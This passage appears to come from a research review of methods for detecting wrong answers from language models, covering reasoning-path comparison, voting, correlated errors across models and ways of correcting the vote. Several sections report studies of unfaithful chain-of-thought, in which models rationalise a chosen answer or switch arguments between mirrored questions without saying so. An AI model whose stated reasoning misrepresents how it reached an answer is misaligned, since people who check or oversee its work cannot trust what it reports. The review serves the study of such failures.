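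On GPT-4's HotpotQA answers, the step comparison caught 68 wrong answers that the vote had accepted, but it also rejected 53 right ones. Xu and colleagues read those 53 cases:

| Reason for rejecting a right answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| The smaller model saw a conflict where there was none | 18 |
| The paths really did conflict | 14 |
| Some paths included extra details that were true | 14 |
| The paths reached the answer by different valid routes | 7 |

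The last row shows a problem with the method. If one path reaches the answer Canberra through the constitution and another through the location of Parliament House, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two paths that make the same argument. But the score can be low because few sentences in either path support those in the other.

False alarms do less harm if a rejection only prompts the model to look something up. Xu and colleagues combined their check with a method that rewrites suspicious paths using retrieved documents. Using the check instead of a vote to choose the suspicious paths raised accuracy from 49.7 to 52.6 percent on HotpotQA and from 60.6 to 63.4 percent on 2WikiMultihop. The documents always included the ones needed to answer the question, so a real search might help less.

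### How RACE compares long reasoning

Reasoning models often write pages of guesses and repeated checks, so their reasoning paths are hard to compare sentence by sentence. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a method called RACE in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. RACE first reduces each path to its essential steps. In one of their examples, three of four answers mention New York City, but the paths behind them differ and contain unsupported claims.

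RACE starts with one main answer from greedy decoding and five sampled answers. A model with 8 billion parameters then reads the question, the answer and the full reasoning, and writes the few steps that lead to the answer. To train this model, the researchers had a larger model write several summaries of each reasoning path. They kept summaries that led to the right answer, chose the shortest, and discarded any that didn't match the original reasoning.

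The next part of RACE measures how strongly the sampled paths contradict the main one:

contradiction = Σ over main steps j of wⱼ × (1/N) × Σ over sampled paths i of P(step j and path i conflict)

*N* is the number of sampled paths. The weight wⱼ depends on how much attention the extraction model pays to step *j* when it processes the main answer, and the weights add up to one. Here is an invented main path that ends in Sydney:

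| Step | Weight | Average chance of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Australia became a federation in 1901 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The federal parliament sits in Sydney | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The seat of parliament is the capital | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The contradiction score is 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Most of the score comes from the claim about parliament, which the other paths tend to contradict. If every path had instead contained the claim that Sydney is the largest city, the score would be near zero.

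RACE then adds three other measures. *Answer uncertainty* is the entropy of the sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning, adjusted for how similar the answers in each group are. *Alignment* tests whether the reasoning supports the answers by giving the extraction model the main steps and measuring how uncertain it is about the tokens of each sampled answer. The last measure is the share of names in the original reasoning that are missing from the extracted steps, since many abandoned ideas may be a sign of guessing. A higher total means the main answer is more likely to be wrong.

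These results on HotpotQA show how often a wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a right one (50 percent by guessing):

| Model | Answer uncertainty only | Contradiction, full reasoning | Contradiction, extracted steps | All of RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.5% | 61.2% | 75.0% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.0% | 58.5% | 75.5% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.2% | 65.6% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
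| QwQ-32B | 78.2% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 81.0% |

Contradictions in the full reasoning are a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong, probably because the text contains so many ideas that the model considered and dropped. Contradictions between the extracted steps work much better. They are at least as useful as comparing answers, and combining the measures usually helps a little more. SQuAD, another set of questions, was an exception: RACE scored 77.4 percent for QwQ-32B, while answer uncertainty alone scored 79.2.

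The share of omitted names was nearly useless by itself, at 51 to 57 percent. A path omits a name whether it considers Canberra and wrongly settles on Sydney or considers Sydney and rightly rejects it.

The extraction model also receives the answer before it picks out the steps. If the answer is Sydney, its task is to find steps that lead to Sydney, and it may leave out a passage in the original path that gave a good reason for doubt. The summary could then look more coherent than the reasoning it came from.

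Other researchers later got mixed results with RACE. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It scored 86.6 percent for Qwen3-8B but only 49.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The original paper had reported 81.8 percent for the DeepSeek model on the same dataset. Three other methods that compare sampled answers also scored about 50 percent for that model in the new test, so the low score may be due to the test set-up rather than RACE.

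Zhang, Guo and colleagues' own method uses the model's internal state instead of comparing written steps. During training, it slightly disturbs that state at the end of the reasoning and records whether the answer changes. It then learns to recognise unstable answers from a single reasoning path. It scored 86.6 percent for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, compared with 67.6 percent for RACE. However, a model that associates Australia strongly enough with Sydney could still give Sydney after every disturbance, so its wrong answer would look stable.

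### When the answer comes first

Both methods treat a reasoning path as evidence for its answer. The main objection is that the model may choose Sydney first and then generate reasoning that leads to it. Such reasoning is called a *rationalisation*, and it gives no independent evidence for the answer.

A convincing path should count for less if the model could easily have written one for a wrong answer. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

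odds after = odds before × P(convincing path | answer is right) ÷ P(convincing path | answer is wrong)

Suppose a candidate answer has a 0.4 probability of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. If the model writes a convincing path for 60 percent of right candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones, a convincing path raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.8. If the model writes a convincing path for 95 percent of right candidates and 90 percent of wrong ones, the probability rises only to 0.41.

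A model can settle on an answer long before it writes the answer down, so the order of the text doesn't show whether the reasoning or the answer came first. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off each reasoning path after each sentence in turn and having the model answer from what remained. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably reached its conclusion before writing the second half.

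Reasoning that comes after the conclusion isn't always misleading. A model might recall Canberra immediately and then correctly cite the constitution, which rules out Sydney even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Asking a question in both directions gives clearer evidence of rationalisation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no.

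In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash has to determine whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasons that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answers no. When the question is whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasons that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answers no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 tries and to the second in 126. A majority vote on the second question would therefore return the wrong answer, and the model's change of standard is visible only when the two questions are compared.

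Each model answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that kind. These are the shares of unfaithful pairs:

| Model | Share | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
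| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

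All of these models are now at least a generation old. The low rates also call for some caution. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 percent, which fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions. One of the researchers later judged 2 percent of a sample of the remaining pairs to be ambiguous. That is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for nine of the sixteen entries, although an ambiguous pair wouldn't necessarily meet the criteria for unfaithfulness.

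More thinking didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a short thinking budget, it declined to answer at least once on 27.1 percent of the questions, often because it lacked information. That share fell to 6.5 percent with a long budget, and in some cases the model invented reasons to answer yes or no.

Another explanation is that changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, so faulty recall could explain some of them. In another 18 percent, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which is harder to explain by faulty recall. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean toward yes or no in the model's internal state before it began reasoning.

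They conclude that a reasoning path is more useful for discounting an answer than for confirming it, which fits the step comparisons above. If two paths contradict each other, at least one contains a mistake, but a lack of contradictions could mean that the model keeps writing the same rationalisation.

### Arguments make wrong options seem plausible

Rationalisations can also mislead whoever judges them. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o write arguments for and against options in 100 everyday questions, one right option and one wrong option for each. People and 17 language models rated the options from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. For the half of the questions that came from CommonsenseQA, the average ratings were:

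| Raters and option | No argument | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, right option | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.70 |
| People, wrong option | 2.41 | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| OpenAI models, right option | 4.30 | 4.55 | 3.76 |
| OpenAI models, wrong option | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.49 |
| Other models, right option | 3.64 | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Other models, wrong option | 2.40 | 3.32 | 2.70 |

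A supporting argument raised the models' ratings of wrong options by about one point, more than twice as much as it raised people's ratings. The arguments may have raised OpenAI models' ratings more because another OpenAI model wrote them, but the other models' ratings rose nearly as much.

People rated right options lower after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes readers doubt that it is obvious. Supporting arguments narrowed the gap between ratings of right and wrong options for every group. A judge that reads a well-written argument for Sydney may therefore find it harder to tell Sydney from Canberra than a judge that sees only the two names.

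### Planting a false argument

Another way to test whether reasoning governs an answer is to change the reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, and counted only cases where the planted argument led to a different answer than the model's own reasoning did.

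To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer had to take the same side throughout, with and without the planted argument, unless the model explained a change. Second, the planted argument had to change which side the model's later reasoning or answer took. By this measure, 49.7 percent of cases were unfaithful.

That figure doesn't mean that reasoning had no effect on half of the answers. Suppose that a model normally argues for Canberra and answers Canberra, and the researchers plant an argument for Sydney:

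| What the model does next | Faithful under the formula? |
|---|---|
| Argues for Sydney and answers Sydney | Yes |
| Argues for Sydney but answers Canberra without explanation | No |
| Explains the mistake, argues for Canberra and answers Canberra | No |

The third response is the best, but it fails because the model has not switched to the opposite position in either its reasoning or its answer. A high score can therefore mean that a model follows false arguments easily. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 73.3 percent, and Magistral-Small lowest, at 26.1 percent.

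The second response is the more serious problem for anyone who checks steps. Han and colleagues found that breaks of this general kind, where a model changes its position without explaining why, caused most of the failures. These breaks were especially common in mathematics and code, where a model can correct an error without saying so and reach the right answer. A check that read only the steps would then reject that answer.

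Training may contribute. Two small models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, scored about 60 percent after training on example answers, but adding reinforcement learning lowered their scores to 46.3 and 50.9 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour correct final answers without requiring the reasoning to match them. After controlling for model and task, they found almost no relation between accuracy and faithfulness.

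### Hiding the candidate

One remedy is to have the model write its reasoning without seeing the candidate answer being tested. When GPT-4o wrote the arguments for Palta and colleagues, it was told which option to defend, and it produced persuasive cases for wrong options. A model told to defend Sydney as Australia's capital will produce reasons in Sydney's favour, but it should be less likely to do so if asked to explain how Australia chose its capital. Palta and colleagues didn't test this, so their experiment can't show how much hiding the candidate would help.

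A model can be biased toward a candidate answer even when the prompt doesn't mention it. An ordinary vote already samples reasoning paths from a question that names no city, and the model can be biased toward Sydney from the first word, just as the models given the reversed questions were biased toward yes or no.

A stricter version would split the task between two conversations. In the first, the model would list the rules and events that shaped the choice of a capital, without naming the city. In the second, it would receive that list and decide which candidates fit. Gekhman and colleagues did something similar with the kings of Nepal. The hundred-mile rule would exclude Sydney, but the model would still have to recall Canberra. If the list left out that rule, the model would have no basis for rejecting Sydney in the second conversation.

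### Checking each step in a fresh context

A model can also check a claim in a new conversation, where its earlier reasoning, such as the confused paragraphs about Thessaloniki, can't influence the verdict.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. The models had often justified an early error with claims they could otherwise have rejected. The percentages cover only false claims, so they don't show how many true ones the models would also have rejected.

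Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar in harder mathematics. In one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but in a separate conversation the same model labelled the step that ruled out the other values as invalid.

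Checking a claim in a fresh context can catch one that the model made only to defend its answer. It is much less useful when the model makes the same mistake every time it is asked. If the model has learned that Australia's Parliament sits in Sydney, it will probably accept that claim in every new conversation.

True steps can also lead to a false answer. "Sydney is Australia's largest city" and "Sydney is a centre of business and culture" would both pass a check, but neither implies that Sydney is the capital. The mistake is the unstated premise that the largest city is the capital, so a checker has to write out that premise and test it too.

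### Requiring support for the rivals

The third remedy is to ask the model for the best argument for each candidate answer and compare the arguments, much as REFLEX does with its network of statements and rules. A good argument that Sydney is Australia's capital is weak evidence until it has been compared with the best argument for Canberra.

In Palta and colleagues' study, when an OpenAI model was given a supporting argument for only the wrong option, it rated that option 3.27 on average and the right one 4.30, a gap of 1.03. With a supporting argument for each, the gap was 1.28. Giving both options an argument therefore recovered some of the lead lost to the one-sided argument, but did not restore the original lead of 2.06. The raters saw each option separately, so a judge that compared the arguments side by side might do better or worse.

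Adding arguments against each option didn't restore the right options' full lead either. It lowered the models' ratings of right options and left their ratings of wrong ones slightly higher than with no arguments. Right options still rated higher on average, by 1.27 for OpenAI's models and 0.58 for the others. But if the question resembled these, a judge with a strong initial preference for Sydney would have had a better chance of rejecting it before reading any arguments.

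Even when the candidates are treated equally, a model trained on far more text about Sydney than about Canberra can write a longer and more detailed case for Sydney. The judge needs to look for facts that would be surprising if the candidate were wrong. Sydney's size would not be surprising, because Sydney is the largest city whether or not it is the capital. A constitutional rule that the capital must be at least a hundred miles from Sydney would be very surprising if Sydney were the capital, but the judge can weigh that rule only if one of the arguments mentions it.

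## Wrong answers shared by many paths and many models

If most of a model's reasoning paths reach the same wrong answer, sampling more paths makes that answer more likely to win the vote. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, wrote 64 reasoning paths per question. Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single path with that of a vote over 64.

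### Most questions can lose while the average rises

Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. It still raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and Llama's from 27.3 to 31.3 percent.

Both results can hold because the gains are larger than the losses. When a wrong answer is the most common, a vote over many paths almost never returns the right one, so the question loses whatever accuracy a single path had. That loss stays below 50 points because the right answer is less common than the wrong one. When the right answer is the most common, the vote nearly always returns it, and the gain can approach 75 points if all four options were almost equally common. In the experiment, the largest loss and gain were 47 and 66 points for Qwen, and 46 and 70 for Llama.

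Ten invented questions show the effect on the average:

| | Questions | Single path | Large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer leads | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| The right answer leads | 4 | 65% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 38% | 40% |

The 56.6 percent figure counts every loss, however small. A question that Qwen gets right on 2 percent of single paths and never in a vote counts the same as one where accuracy falls by 47 points. Llama's result also means less than Qwen's, because Llama's single paths were barely more accurate than guessing, which would get 25 percent.

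### Three signals that didn't help

Voting only on the questions where it helps could avoid these losses. Bahuguna used the right answers to pick the best number of paths for each question, from 1 to 64, which raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6 percent. Bahuguna picked the number and measured accuracy on the same samples, so the realistic gain over a single path is probably 10 to 12 points rather than the measured 14.

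Because a user doesn't have the right answers, Bahuguna tested two *gates*, rules for deciding from a few paths whether to accept their most common answer or take the full vote. The first gate sampled eight paths and accepted the most common answer if at least six paths agreed on it. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8 percent with this gate and 36.9 percent with the full vote, and Llama's was 31.2 percent with the gate and 31.3 percent with the full vote.

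Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions:

| Share of paths giving the leading answer | Qwen: leader is right | Llama: leader is right |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Bahuguna has no explanation for this, but part of the gate's failure follows from its design. If six of the first eight paths give the same answer, a vote of 64 paths will usually give it too. The gate saves computation, but it can't return an answer when most paths agree on a different one.

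The second gate averaged entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, across every token in four paths. It also left accuracy almost unchanged, but this time Bahuguna found the reason. An average path had 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. The average entropy was 0.2232 for the whole path and 0.2237 without the answer token, so the gate mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

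Bahuguna then looked at the answer token alone, in a new set of Qwen's paths:

margin = log P(chosen letter) − log P(most probable other letter)

Even the paths that disagreed with the most common answer typically had a margin above 20, or odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of the letter they chose. Across different questions, right answers had slightly larger margins, with 82.0 percent above 10 compared with 76.2 percent of wrong answers. Margins did not clearly differ between right and wrong paths for the *same* question. Once the reasoning in a path supports Sydney, the model chooses Sydney with near certainty, whether or not the other paths agree. Bahuguna didn't build a gate from the margin, so a more complicated rule might still be able to use it.

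In the paper's first version, Bahuguna explained both failed gates by saying that confidence doesn't indicate correctness, but withdrew that explanation after finding that the entropy gate hadn't measured confidence in the answer. Bahuguna also reran the analysis of estimating the best number of votes from a few samples, using 20 random seeds. Three earlier results each failed to hold in the required 16 seeds, and the third version marks them as unsupported. A planned test of the margin on a second model failed because 29 percent of the responses hit the length limit. None of this changes the figures of 56.6 and 65.7 percent.

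### Stronger models repeat their mistakes too

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are far weaker than current frontier models, which get most questions right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. Instead of sampling many paths, they altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, with three versions of each alteration. They then scored how consistent the answers were, from 0 to 1:

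| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third. But this filter still keeps 60 percent of all the errors, and in 77.7 percent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduces consistent wrong answers only from 7.2 to 5.05 percent of all cases.

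The table counts each question once for every kind of alteration and test set-up, so the 1,213 consistent errors come from far fewer questions. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both were consistently wrong on 159, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some of that excess would arise just because hard questions are hard for both models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a frontier model was wrong on GPQA 48 percent of the time even when at least 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed. Agreement generally correlated with correctness, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59, but the correlation was weakest for this model. The paper recommends using agreement to decide where to draw more samples, but not as a confidence score.

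### Detectors that measure consistency

Many programs that flag wrong answers rely on signs of uncertainty, so they tend to miss a mistake that the model makes every time. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested this with 16 older open models. They reworded or rearranged the prompt for each question and measured:

consistency = chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt get the same answer

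A model that answers "Sydney" to nine out of ten versions of a question and "Canberra" to the other scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, this counts as a consistent error.

A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences in consistency. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35 percent with every version of the prompt, varying by less than half a point, yet it changed its answer to 60.5 percent of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues call this *prompt multiplicity*. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same however the researchers arranged the prompt.

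They then tried four detection scores, based on signals such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers, but none did between right and wrong ones, as one would expect if the models repeat popular myths with confidence. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors measure consistency and not correctness, but on Med-HALT and a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, three of the four scores also separated right answers from wrong ones. The tests compare averages across models, so they don't show how well a detector would do on a single answer.

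Giving the models retrieved Wikipedia passages made more of their answers consistently right. It also turned some consistent errors into inconsistent ones, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Ganesh and colleagues treat that as a drawback, but it could help a path-consistency check, since an error that varies with the wording is easier to catch.

### Different models, same wrong option

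Asking several models should help if each has its own misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this on two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models they calculated:

error agreement = questions both get wrong with the same answer ÷ questions both get wrong

| Leaderboard | Models | Average error agreement | If wrong answers were random |
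|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

The random figures understate how often unrelated models would agree, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70 percent of mistaken models would pick Sydney and 15 percent would pick each of two other cities, two unrelated models would give the same answer in 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 percent of the cases where both are wrong. So an agreement rate of 60 percent doesn't prove that the models learned the mistake from the same source. Whatever the cause, shared wrong answers can lead a vote to the wrong result.

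When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. On HELM, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More recent models show the same pattern on a narrower subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent.

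The vote lost partly because of shared errors, but also because it gave weak models as much weight as strong ones such as Gemini. Command R, for example, was right on only 57.7 percent of the questions. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent, so the vote still did much better than a model picked at random.

For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. This doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7 percent of the time. Some failures were also due to the questions themselves, since a few of the hardest ones asked about a document that the models hadn't received.

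### Nine models, about two votes

The strength of the correlation between errors determines how much a panel's votes are worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors:

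effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With φ at 0.391, the nine models count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8 percent. In a simulation where the models' errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94 percent. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. However, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer and chose many items on which annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose.

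A panel can outperform its individual judges even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) combines 21 judges in a system for labelling e-commerce data. They amount to about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

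### Finding mistakes that two models share

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong and a person can look into it. When both accept the same false claim, nothing signals a problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

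false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 percent of them. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both will accept 4.2 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0 percent. In this example, improving the models' accuracy helps more than making them more varied.

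Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open models of 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Probes had less false agreement than the models' text answers (9.1 percent against 13.3 percent) because they were more accurate, though their errors were no more independent.

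The researchers also devised a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing any right answers. Each test uses two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both have made the same mistake. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a minimum for false agreement.

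In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the lower bound on false agreement is 6 percent, while the actual rate is 10 percent. In the other 4 pairs, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as correct verdicts.

Two models that consistently take Sydney for Australia's capital would add nothing to the floor. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of what two models both accepted in their text answers was false, but the provable floor was only 2 to 11 percent.

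Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of both models to find the hidden errors. It rated a shared error as more suspicious than a true claim 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. On datasets it hadn't trained on, this fell to 64 to 66 percent. A detector that used only one of the two models did just as well, and probes trained to tell true claims from false ones reached 90 percent. Shared errors therefore seem to have no distinctive pattern in the internal states, and the best way to find them is to get better at recognising false claims.

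### Correcting the vote

The surprisingly popular rule rejected Philadelphia by comparing the vote with people's predictions of it. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted it to models and found that it did worse than a majority vote. They replaced the predictions with statistics from many questions, which show how often one model picks an option when another model picks it. Each option gets a score:

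score = actual votes − expected votes

In one of their examples, models A and B are always right, while C and D guess between two options. Suppose A and B answer Canberra, and C and D answer Sydney. A and B always match, so the probability that A answers Canberra is 1 given B's vote, but 0.5 given C's or D's. The average of these three probabilities is 2/3 for A, and also 2/3 for B. For C and D the average is 1/2, so the expected number of votes for Canberra is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.33. Canberra gets only 2, so the rule picks Sydney.

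*Inverse surprising popularity* turns the calculation round. It asks what each model's vote would have implied if that model had given the other answer. B's vote now implies a probability of 0 that A answers Canberra, and the expected total for Canberra falls to 1.67:

| | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 2 | 2 |
| Score, surprisingly popular rule | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Score, inverse rule | +0.33 | −0.33 |

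Ai and colleagues prove that, on average, the inverse rule scores the right answer at least as high as a majority vote does, and a majority vote scores it at least as high as the original rule does. Their main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer, but they also extend it to a more general setting.

That assumption matters a great deal when wrong answers are popular. The inverse rule favours A and B because their answers match so often, but frequent matches indicate accuracy only if the models' errors are independent. If A and B were copies of a model that is right half the time, their answers would match just as often and the table would be the same.

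The original rule may still be useful for models despite this result. Prelec and colleagues asked people to predict the vote on the Philadelphia question specifically, and the predictions reflected how tempting that mistake was. Statistics averaged over many questions don't include that information. A model might supply it by predicting how other models will answer a particular question.

Another method in the same paper gives each model a weight based on its accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options:

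weight = log((K − 1) × x ÷ (1 − x))

With four options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 3.3, one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 1.5, and one that guesses gets 0. The first model can outvote two models that are right 60 percent of the time. If errors are independent, no other way of combining the answers does better on average. When nobody knows the accuracies, a program can estimate them from how often the models agree.

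| Test | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Accuracy weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four options | 92.6% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| UltraFeedback (preferences) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| MMLU questions with a shared error | 17.2% | 18.7% | 24.8% | not given |

The simulation used the true accuracies, and the other tests used estimates. In the simulation, the original surprisingly popular rule scored 90.5 percent.

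The last row covers questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The right answer can at best tie in a plain vote on these questions, so a low score is unavoidable. Giving the better models more weight corrected some of the answers, but three-quarters were still wrong.

Accuracy weights help most when the panel includes weak models, because they can reduce those models' influence but do little about mistakes that good models share. In *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), the accuracy of seven older models ranged from 63.2 to 95.3 percent, and a plain vote was right on 88.6 percent of questions. Weights calculated from other questions with known answers raised this to 96.2 percent, slightly above the best single model. Kohli's nine judges were much closer in accuracy, and standard weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the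 panel and independent voters, even when they used the right answers.

### Learning when to trust a minority

A program can also use labelled examples to learn when the most common answer is likely to be wrong. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained one on the responses of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its inputs include the similarity of the responses, each model's stated confidence, a small model's ratings of the reasoning, and each model's past accuracy.

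On TruthfulQA, the program was right 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for a majority vote and 45.1 percent for the best single model. On questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and an option such as "I don't know", it chose the falsehood 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for the majority vote.

These figures may be unreliable. Kallem reports 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, and one example describes two cautious answers out of three as a minority. Even if the gain is real, the program can't help when all three models repeat the same myth.

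### Training on the majority answer

Training can also use the majority answer in place of a known right answer. In one form of label-free reinforcement learning, a program samples several paths, finds the most common answer and rewards the paths that reached it. The reward makes similar paths more likely.

A simplified case with two answers shows where this can lead. Let *p* be the model's probability of answering Canberra. Ignoring each path's own effect on the vote, the average push that training gives to the log-odds of Canberra is proportional to:

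p × (1 − p) × (P(Canberra wins the vote) − P(Sydney wins the vote))

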